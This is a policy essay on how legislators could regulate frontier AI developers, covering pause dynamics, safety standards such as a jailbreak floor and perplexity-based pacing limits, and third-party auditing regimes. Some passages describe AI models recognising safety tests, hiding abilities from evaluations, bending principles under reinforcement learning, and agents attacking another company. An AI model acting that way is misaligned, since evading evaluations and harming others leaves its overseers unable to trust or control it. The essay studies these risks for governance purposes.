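A rule that covers only domestic developers may give foreign developers an advantage. According to a 2026 article by Felstead, Anthropic has warned that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause therefore include the participation of several leading laboratories in more than one country and a way to check that all of them have stopped.

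The size of the problem depends on what the rule requires. According to Just Security, a recent US executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before a new frontier model's release, and the government had earlier considered 90 days. Thirty days is about 14% to 25% of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models have in cyber capabilities, and 90 days is 43% to 75%. A company can keep working on its next model during a review, so it wouldn't fall behind by the full length of the review. A year-long halt to development would set a company back by far more than the whole lead.

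Developers can't escape every rule by moving abroad. New York's law, for example, can apply to a company that trains its models elsewhere and offers them in the state. A government could also require imported and domestic models to meet the same standard. But the government would still struggle to control foreign models that people download, so it should judge a proposed requirement partly by how much protection the requirement would provide if those models remained available.

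### Duties based on risk

A company may count as a frontier developer because of one model, even if most of its products pose little danger. If the law applied the same duties to everything the company made, a translation tool might need the same tests for weapons risks as that model. Meanwhile, a smaller company with an unusually good biology model might have no duties at all. Both results would be hard to defend if the law is meant to prevent harm.

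The Schiff and Banks bill instead defines the risks it covers by what an AI system could do, and it protects cooperation by private organisations of any size. But the bill only permits companies to cooperate, so a mistake about the size of a risk matters less than it would in a law that imposed fines. Under a law with fines, companies would also need to know before training whether a duty applied, and they can't learn that from capability tests.

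Regulators can combine the two approaches. They could require every company in the group to test its models for dangerous capabilities, then use the results to decide which further duties apply to each model. Two companies whose models posed the same danger would then have to provide the same protection, even if one company was much larger. However, inaccurate tests could lead regulators to apply the stricter duties to the wrong models.

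### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better evidence.

| Factual question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do attackers switch models after a refusal? | Records of banned users from several companies, and investigations of real misuse |
| How often would a regulator notice a missing safeguard? | Trial inspections of systems with faults that the inspectors don't know about |
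| How much does compliance cost? | Accounts from large and small companies already covered by state laws |
| How long do safeguards on closed models delay misuse? | Repeated tests of closed and open-weight models for the same dangerous capability |
| Do competitors slow down when one company does? | Changes in rivals' spending and release dates after a pause such as Anthropic's in November |

Theory alone can't settle how rivals will respond when one laboratory holds back. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make them either slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company keeps.

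Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Given Gan's results, one person might choose the 69-month rule to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Another might accept a 47% chance to limit the delay to a year, perhaps because they expect AI to cure diseases that would kill people during a longer delay. The model can't show which choice is better, because Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone outside the companies.

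People also disagree about fairness and power. A small developer may think it unfair to pay the same $10 million as a company a hundred times its size, while a person harmed by its model may see no reason to accept less protection because the developer was small. Supporters of open weights may tolerate more misuse to keep a few companies from controlling AI, while their opponents may accept more concentrated control to reduce misuse. Legislators have to make these judgements openly, because safety tests can't determine how much risk the public should accept or who should pay to reduce it.

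## Choosing what a common requirement should demand

Legislators who agree that every frontier developer should face the same requirement may still have different laws in mind. One may want every company to publish the same documents, while another wants every model to pass the same test. A common requirement can standardise the documents, the process, the measured result, or a rule that more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards.

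| What is the same | What outsiders can compare | How a developer could comply without becoming safer | Who bears the heaviest burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | What each company promises and discloses | Describe weak safeguards accurately | Small companies with few legal and policy staff |
| Process | Whether each company took the required steps | Take the steps and ignore the findings | Small companies, and those that release models often |
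| Measured result | How models score on one test | Train the model to pass that test | Companies with weak safeguards, and open-weight developers |
| Capability-linked rule | Whether equally dangerous models have equal protection | Test so poorly that the danger doesn't show | Companies with the most dangerous models, whatever their size |

### Paperwork and process

California's Senate Bill 53 mostly requires documentation. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. This makes sense while nobody knows which practices work best. But suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert attacks on each new model and another promises to test "as appropriate". Both have published a framework, but the second developer can keep its promise with a single afternoon of testing.

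A process requirement removes some of that freedom by making every developer take the same steps. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. Rubio-Licht reported that the FRONTIER Act, the House proposal that OpenAI backs, would require frontier developers to have them.

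If such a bill became law, outsiders could compare how much access each company gave its evaluators. They couldn't conclude that two companies that gave equal access had equally safe models, because one might fix every fault the evaluators found and the other none. Miranda Bogen warned that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" without a duty to fix those faults. A required process can also delay some developers more than others. If the law required a month of outside testing before each release, a company that released six models a year would wait six months in total, compared with one month for a company that released one.

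### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its jailbreak leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, so it specifies a result and lets developers choose their defences. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that some developers' defences already stop in live products, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

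*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a floor. A model that fails to meet it is vulnerable to techniques that comparable models can stop, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other techniques. A regulator could therefore use a failure as grounds for action, but shouldn't let a developer advertise a pass as proof of safety.

A developer could also pass by training its model to recognise the listed techniques. Such a model might stop 99 of 100 published attacks but only 60 of 100 similar ones that its developer has never seen. A test would reveal this weakness only if it included unseen attacks. A tester could use attacks like those that FAR.AI held back from its July tests. FAR.AI also plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences evolve.

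A standard built from existing defences can't cover a new kind of attack that no company has yet learned to stop, however dangerous it is. The approach therefore works best for bringing weak developers up to the level of strong ones, which the July results showed was needed. A regulator couldn't use it to judge whether even the best-protected model was safe enough to release.

### Linking safeguards to capability

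Companies' own safety frameworks already link safeguards to capability. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 6, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for turning policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Because the bars would apply to "continued development", a company would have to meet them before training a stronger model, even if it never planned to release that model.

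If a regulator made each company follow its own framework, the companies would face different requirements. OpenAI sorts models into High and Critical levels, while Anthropic uses different thresholds, so the two could put equally dangerous models in different categories. A regulator would need a common hazard scale, with each level defined and tested the same way for every company.

Suppose a model reaches the upper level of such a scale if it raises the share of novices who complete a simulated weapons task by at least 10 percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of this kind, in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack in simulation, some with the model and some without. If a model truly raises the success rate by 15 points, from 10% to 25%, and the developer tests 20 novices in each group, there is about a 26% chance that the measured increase will be below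 10 points and the stricter duties will not apply. With 200 in each group, the chance falls to about 8%.

A developer that wanted lighter duties would therefore have a reason to run a small study. The regulator could reverse this incentive by placing a model in the upper level until its developer shows that the increase is probably below 10 points. A small study would leave too much uncertainty to show this.

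### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

Most real proposals combine several kinds of requirement. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation:

- assessments of the risks from commercially released models
- tests and audits
- evaluators embedded in each company
- a speed limit that stops AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement)
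- a slower pace for the most advanced AI, so that safety work can keep up.

Risk assessments are largely paperwork, while audits and embedded evaluators are processes. The last two principles would limit how fast companies make AI more capable, so a law based on them would need a way to measure that progress. Amodei argued in September that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that companies should use the time to make their models safer while outside evaluators confirm that they have.

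Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. Any common test can miss faults, and if passing it protected a developer from liability, the developer would have little reason to fix them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He would let Congress override state laws on frontier safety only where the federal law covers the same specific matter, but sees more room for national rules on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels.

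Amodei's position differs from the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which would override state AI laws for three years. A month before the essay appeared, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that a critic considered much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Legislators should judge a developer by the bill text it supports, because both strict and lenient laws can fit a principle such as "testing and auditing".

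Congress has yet to choose between these approaches. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Even then, the White House might oppose a bill.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI has suggested a common measure of progress for such limits. In a post dated November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer calculates it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, before seeing it. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model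 gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

Suppose two models read "The chef opened" and have to predict the next four words, each of which is one token.

| Correct next word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| oven | 0.25 | 0.5 |
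| door | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| slowly | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Log-perplexity** | **1.15** | **0.58** |
| **Perplexity** | **3.2** | **1.8** |

Model A's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely words. Model B predicts better, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" or "cross-entropy loss".

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.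 This is a capability-linked rule, with perplexity as the measure of capability.

Perplexity has some advantages over the alternatives. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures improvements in training efficiency, which a fixed limit on training compute misses.

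OpenAI's figures show how quickly models could reach a limit. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one, so even a small measurement error could determine whether a company had to stop.

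### The dispute over perplexity limits

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. As Lorica summarised the post, a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

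There is good evidence that perplexity misses a large part of capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

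In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in capability such a limit would not affect. He collected 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

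If the same were true of closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would be true of them, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller. But a regulator that wanted only a moderate slowdown could regard halving the speed as a success.

Developers could also manipulate perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

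A company could cheat less obviously. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.65, below the minimum of 0.70 that the rule allows. If its developer trained it to give a probability of 0.001 to one correct token in 50, its measured log-perplexity would be about 0.98 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 6.91, or 0.78, and the company would appear to comply comfortably. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and try to recover hidden abilities with some further training. They think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, but might disagree about whether an unusual training objective was cheating or ordinary research.

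A more easily answered objection is that companies split text into tokens differently, so equally good predictions can get different scores. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 120 on a 500-character passage. If one developer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference, giving both models 0.24. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for tokenization wasn't hard, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared test text.

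Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning is harder to settle. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model only through later training, and reinforcement learning can cause alignment problems. Pachocki wrote in his September essay that a model trained hard enough on difficult goals can learn to bend its apparently good principles to reach them. But he also wrote that better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. A cap on pretraining might therefore make a model's intentions worse but its reasoning easier to check, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

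Better training methods, Kaplan's other concern, could make a limit fragile, because capabilities could jump quickly if a company later broke the limit or someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on such methods too, but they support a perplexity limit under a reasonable outside adjudicator because it would gain some time and could lead to a better standard.

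*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. It sets three conditions for a workable definition: restricting the activity must slow progress substantially, companies must not be able to escape the limit by relabelling their work, and experts must largely agree on what counts. Such a limit could cover reinforcement learning and research on better methods, which a perplexity limit leaves out. But a regulator would have to decide whether a given experiment was capability research or safety research, and many experiments are both. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress.

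The evidence supports using perplexity as one trigger among several. For example, a law could require outside testing when a new model crosses either a perplexity limit or a threshold on dangerous-capability tests. A model whose developer relied on reinforcement learning would still cross the capability threshold, and a model that hid its abilities in those tests might still cross the perplexity limit. A regulator can't use perplexity to decide which safeguards a model needs, because perplexity doesn't distinguish knowledge of poetry from knowledge of pathogens.

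### Resistance to misuse in all four forms

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. The table shows how it could write the duty in each form and how two kinds of developer could comply. The numbers are invented.

| Form | The duty | Hosted developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Publish the test methods, the results and a description of the safeguards | Reports results with its filters on and off | Reports results before and after testers remove the model's refusal training |
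| Process | Give outside experts 200 hours to attack the model, and fix serious faults before release | Gives experts the product and a version without filters | Gives experts the weights and lets them retrain the model, because it can't recall copies later |
| Measured result | No attack in a shared test gets useful answers to more than 2% of dangerous requests | Can rely on filters, monitoring and refusal training | Must pass without its own filters, and after a fixed amount of retraining by testers |
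| Capability-linked rule | Meet the 2% limit if the unprotected model raises novices' success by 10 points or more | Keeps its filters on for as long as the model is above the threshold | Removes dangerous material from the training data until the model is below the threshold, or withholds the weights |

The same model can comply with one form of requirement and fail another. Suppose a hosted model would raise novices' success by 25 points without safeguards, but its safeguards let through only 2% of dangerous requests. An open-weight model raises success by only 5 points, but anyone can remove its refusals. Only the hosted model passes the 2% test. Both comply with the capability-linked rule, which exempts the open-weight model from the test because it is below the 10-point threshold.

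That exemption may be too generous. Suppose 1,000 novices seek help from each model, and those the hosted model refuses get no help elsewhere. The hosted model would enable about 5 extra successes (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25), and the open-weight model about 50 (1,000 × 0.05). The less capable open-weight model would cause ten times as much harm, even though its developer had followed the rule. A regulator should therefore base the threshold on how much harm it would accept from a model with no safeguards.

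For catastrophic harm, the acceptable level may be too low to measure. To hold the open-weight model to 5 extra successes per 1,000, the regulator would need a threshold of half a percentage point. If 10% of novices succeed without AI, a study would need more than 50,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. In practice, the regulator would have to set a higher threshold and rely on experts to judge models that fall below it. A process requirement, such as expert review of every powerful open-weight model before release, would then address risks too small for the study to detect.

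The best form of requirement also depends on the risk. Testers can measure resistance to known jailbreaks fairly well, so a law can set a pass mark for it. They are much less able to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, because newer models often recognise the tests. A pass mark for such behaviour could favour models that are good at spotting tests. Until testers have better methods, it would be safer to require access for outside evaluators, disclosure of incidents, and limits on what models can do without a person's approval.

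## Auditing every developer to the same standard

A common safety rule affects two developers equally only if auditors check both with the same care. Suppose each developer could save $3 million by leaving out a required safeguard, and the fine for getting caught is $10 million. One developer's auditor only reads documents and has a 20% chance of noticing the omission. The other's auditor tests the product and has an 80% chance. The expected fines are $2 million and $8 million, so the first developer could expect to profit from breaking the rule, while the second could expect to lose money.

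In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe audits in which an independent third party would verify a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to information the public can't see. The auditor would also judge the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They wrote in January that no audit of this kind existed yet. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and some system cards didn't name the evaluators at all. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain if developers had to hire auditors.

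### The stages of an audit

Suppose a law requires developers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. An auditor is about to check a company that sells a chatbot, supplies a customised version to one large client and uses a stronger model internally.

The auditor has to settle the scope first. An audit of the chatbot alone could correctly find that it is well protected but miss weaker filters on the client's version. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about a whole company based on one part of it. Thieves might also steal the model's weights from a poorly protected training system, even if the chatbot is secure. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance together. A regulator should set the minimum scope, because a developer has reason to leave out its riskiest product.

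The auditor then needs access to a version of the model without filters, to test what would happen if they failed, and to deployment records, to check internal use. Developers worry about leaks, but auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tester's questions, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Hiding the questions stops a developer from training its model to pass. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

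Evidence that the auditor gathers directly is stronger than a written assurance from the company. In this example, the auditor could rerun some of the company's weapons tests, attack the filters with its own methods and ask staff whether they followed the release checklist. It should also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

An auditor's findings should be no broader than the evidence. An auditor who tested a chatbot as configured in November can report finding no serious fault in that configuration, but can't conclude from this that the company is safe. The company should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusion. METR's agreement on Mythos 5.2 let Anthropic edit the text, subject to METR's approval. A common standard could limit such edits to correcting errors and removing secrets.

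Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version for everyone else. In the last stage, correction, the company fixes the fault and the auditor tests again. Findings also need an expiry rule, because a company can change a filter the day after the audit. The researchers suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, checking new models at release and continuously monitoring fast-changing parts such as filters.

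### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an API, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment |
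| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Faults outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
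| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | As above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. That may be reasonable for a routine check, but not when a company could gain billions by hiding a training run. The researchers count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

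Two developers' results are hard to compare if their audits were at different levels. Suppose two companies each have five serious faults. The first company's AAL-1 auditor has a 25% chance of finding each one, and the second's AAL-2 auditor has a 60% chance. The first company then has a 24% chance of a clean report (0.75⁵) and the second only 1% (0.4⁵). The company that accepted the tougher audit will probably look worse, although the two are equally safe.

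Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. One definition of "most advanced" is having produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, an AAL-2 audit priced at $1 million would cost 0.2% of revenue, so cost alone is a weak reason to exempt it.

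### Audit rules in Illinois, California and the EU

Illinois has the strictest duty. Senate Bill 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay gives developers time to combine their compliance programmes for Illinois, California and New York.

The developer hires the auditor and so presumably pays it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Act and that the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost about the same, so the first fine alone gives a company little reason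 to buy a thorough audit.

The Illinois Act requires, in large part, that each developer follow its own safety framework, so a company with vague promises could pass its audit more easily than one with strict promises. Audit results will therefore be comparable only if the law also sets minimum requirements that every framework must meet.

California has started by regulating auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. A covered audit is an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

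Senate Bill 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and neither measure changes that. Assembly Bill 1405 penalises unregistered auditors, not developers whose audits go badly. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some force, because an auditor might have to qualify separately in each state. But a registry could help other states find qualified people if they agreed to recognise it.

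The EU's code of practice focuses on individual models instead. Its signatories arrange outside evaluation of any model that doesn't count as similarly safe or safer. They report to the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public sees a summary. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act itself.

These regimes also cover different risks. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while the California and New York laws cover them only in part. The code also partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the two state laws leave out. Illinois used much the same template as those states, so a developer may pass an audit there without being checked for problems that a European evaluator would examine.

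### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
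- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By December 31, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

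The order of these dates is awkward because companies will hire auditors a month before they must finish the standards the auditors will check. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that one company's strict controls and another's weak ones were both "operating as intended".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the omission is easy to confirm by reading the accord. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board, and the companies haven't agreed to publish them. The companies are supposed to fix faults, but the accord sets no penalty if they don't.

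### Who should check the developers

A government examiner doesn't depend on developers for income, and a legislature can give it power to demand documents. The examiner can also use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits would probably need government involvement for these reasons, but they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff or speed.

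Political pressure is another weakness. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the department. The article doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But a developer that had quarrelled with the White House could reasonably doubt that the centre would treat it the same as its rivals, and the public could doubt a favourable report on a White House ally.

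Competing private auditors could grow faster and specialise, for instance in biology or information security. Their main weakness is that the company they examine usually chooses and pays them.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third approach: a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the brokerage firms it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Constantin says that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want a single body that would also certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

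An industry-funded body could pay for scarce experts and apply one set of tests to every member. But it would depend on its largest members for funding, and they might push for tests they already pass. FINRA has authority partly because most US firms that trade securities for the public have to join. A voluntary AI body couldn't discipline a developer that stayed out, and the developer with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to stay out.

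The laboratories' talks haven't yet solved this problem. In mid-September, Rubio-Licht relayed a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a body that would test advanced models before release. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's July tests, wasn't among the three. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, instead called for the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models. The six signatories of the September accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, as Mascellino reported, but none of the December deadlines involves creating a standards body.

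Legislators can combine these models. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under a nonprofit overseer like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This arrangement probably suits a common rule best, because many auditors can work at once while one body checks that they are equally strict. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger evaluation and assessment system to make Senate Bill 53 work.

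### Lenient auditors and unequal access

A developer that can choose its auditor may look for a lenient one. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If the developer can get a private opinion from all five and publish only the most favorable, it has an 83% chance of a clean report (1 − 0.7⁵). Even an honest auditor may soften a finding to win next year's contract.

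Brundage and colleagues would ban audit fees that depend on the result, separate auditing from consulting and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They would also standardise contracts to make it harder for developers to shop for easy terms. Developers would still pay their auditors, so they call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. The regulator could, for example, assign the auditor and collect the fee. Illinois and New York already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and could collect audit fees in a similar way.

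Other industries limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few companies for an auditor that specializes in it to meet that limit easily. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need clients outside frontier AI, or the regulator would have to accept a higher limit.

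Independence is also harder to achieve because qualified people are scarce, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical work under an independent lead. The December agreement gave six companies four weeks to hire auditors, which leaves little time to train new ones. A regulator could require audits of the most dangerous models first and extend the requirement as more auditors qualified, which would be fairer than giving every developer a superficial audit at once.

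Even under the same standard, equally good auditors will reach conclusions of different strength if one developer supplies an unfiltered model and its incident records while another offers only an API. The law should therefore list the minimum access for each level, and a report should state anything the developer refused to provide.

### Confidential findings and advertised passes

Auditors have good reasons to keep some details confidential, such as a working method for stealing a model. But if every report is secret, buyers can't compare developers, and regulators can't tell whether one auditor is more lenient than another. A short public form could give the assurance level, the products covered, any access the developer refused, and the number of serious faults found and still unfixed. These numbers would be comparable only if all auditors defined a serious fault the same way.

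A company may also advertise a pass as proof that it is safe. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for a general endorsement, especially if the auditor also helped design the controls. A developer could pass an AAL-1 audit of its chatbot in March, add a tool that lets the model send emails in April and still display the certificate in May.

Brundage and colleagues propose a certificate that lapses when a material change undermines it, though nobody has agreed on how large a change should count. A regulator could also require any advertisement that mentions an audit to give the audit's date, scope and level. False claims about passing an audit could already break ordinary consumer law.

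### The case for self-regulation and the critics' reply

In October, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Two obvious ones are how independent the auditors must be and what happens if a company ignores them.

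Speed is an advantage of self-regulation. If the signatories keep to their timetable, they will have auditors three months after signing the accord and a year before Illinois requires any. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that President Trump also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. That difficulty is a reason to use skilled auditors with good access, but it doesn't show that companies should decide for themselves whether to act on the findings.

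Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Part of this criticism has support in a New York Times report, cited by Duball, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An outside auditor might have raised the same concerns, but OpenAI could have ignored the auditor too unless it had a duty to fix the fault.

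Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need a way to tell people outside the company when a model fails. The accord leaves room for a stronger system later, saying that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Legislators could keep the companies' four layers and add what they lack: common standards, qualified auditors, a public summary, and a deadline for repairs with a penalty for missing it.
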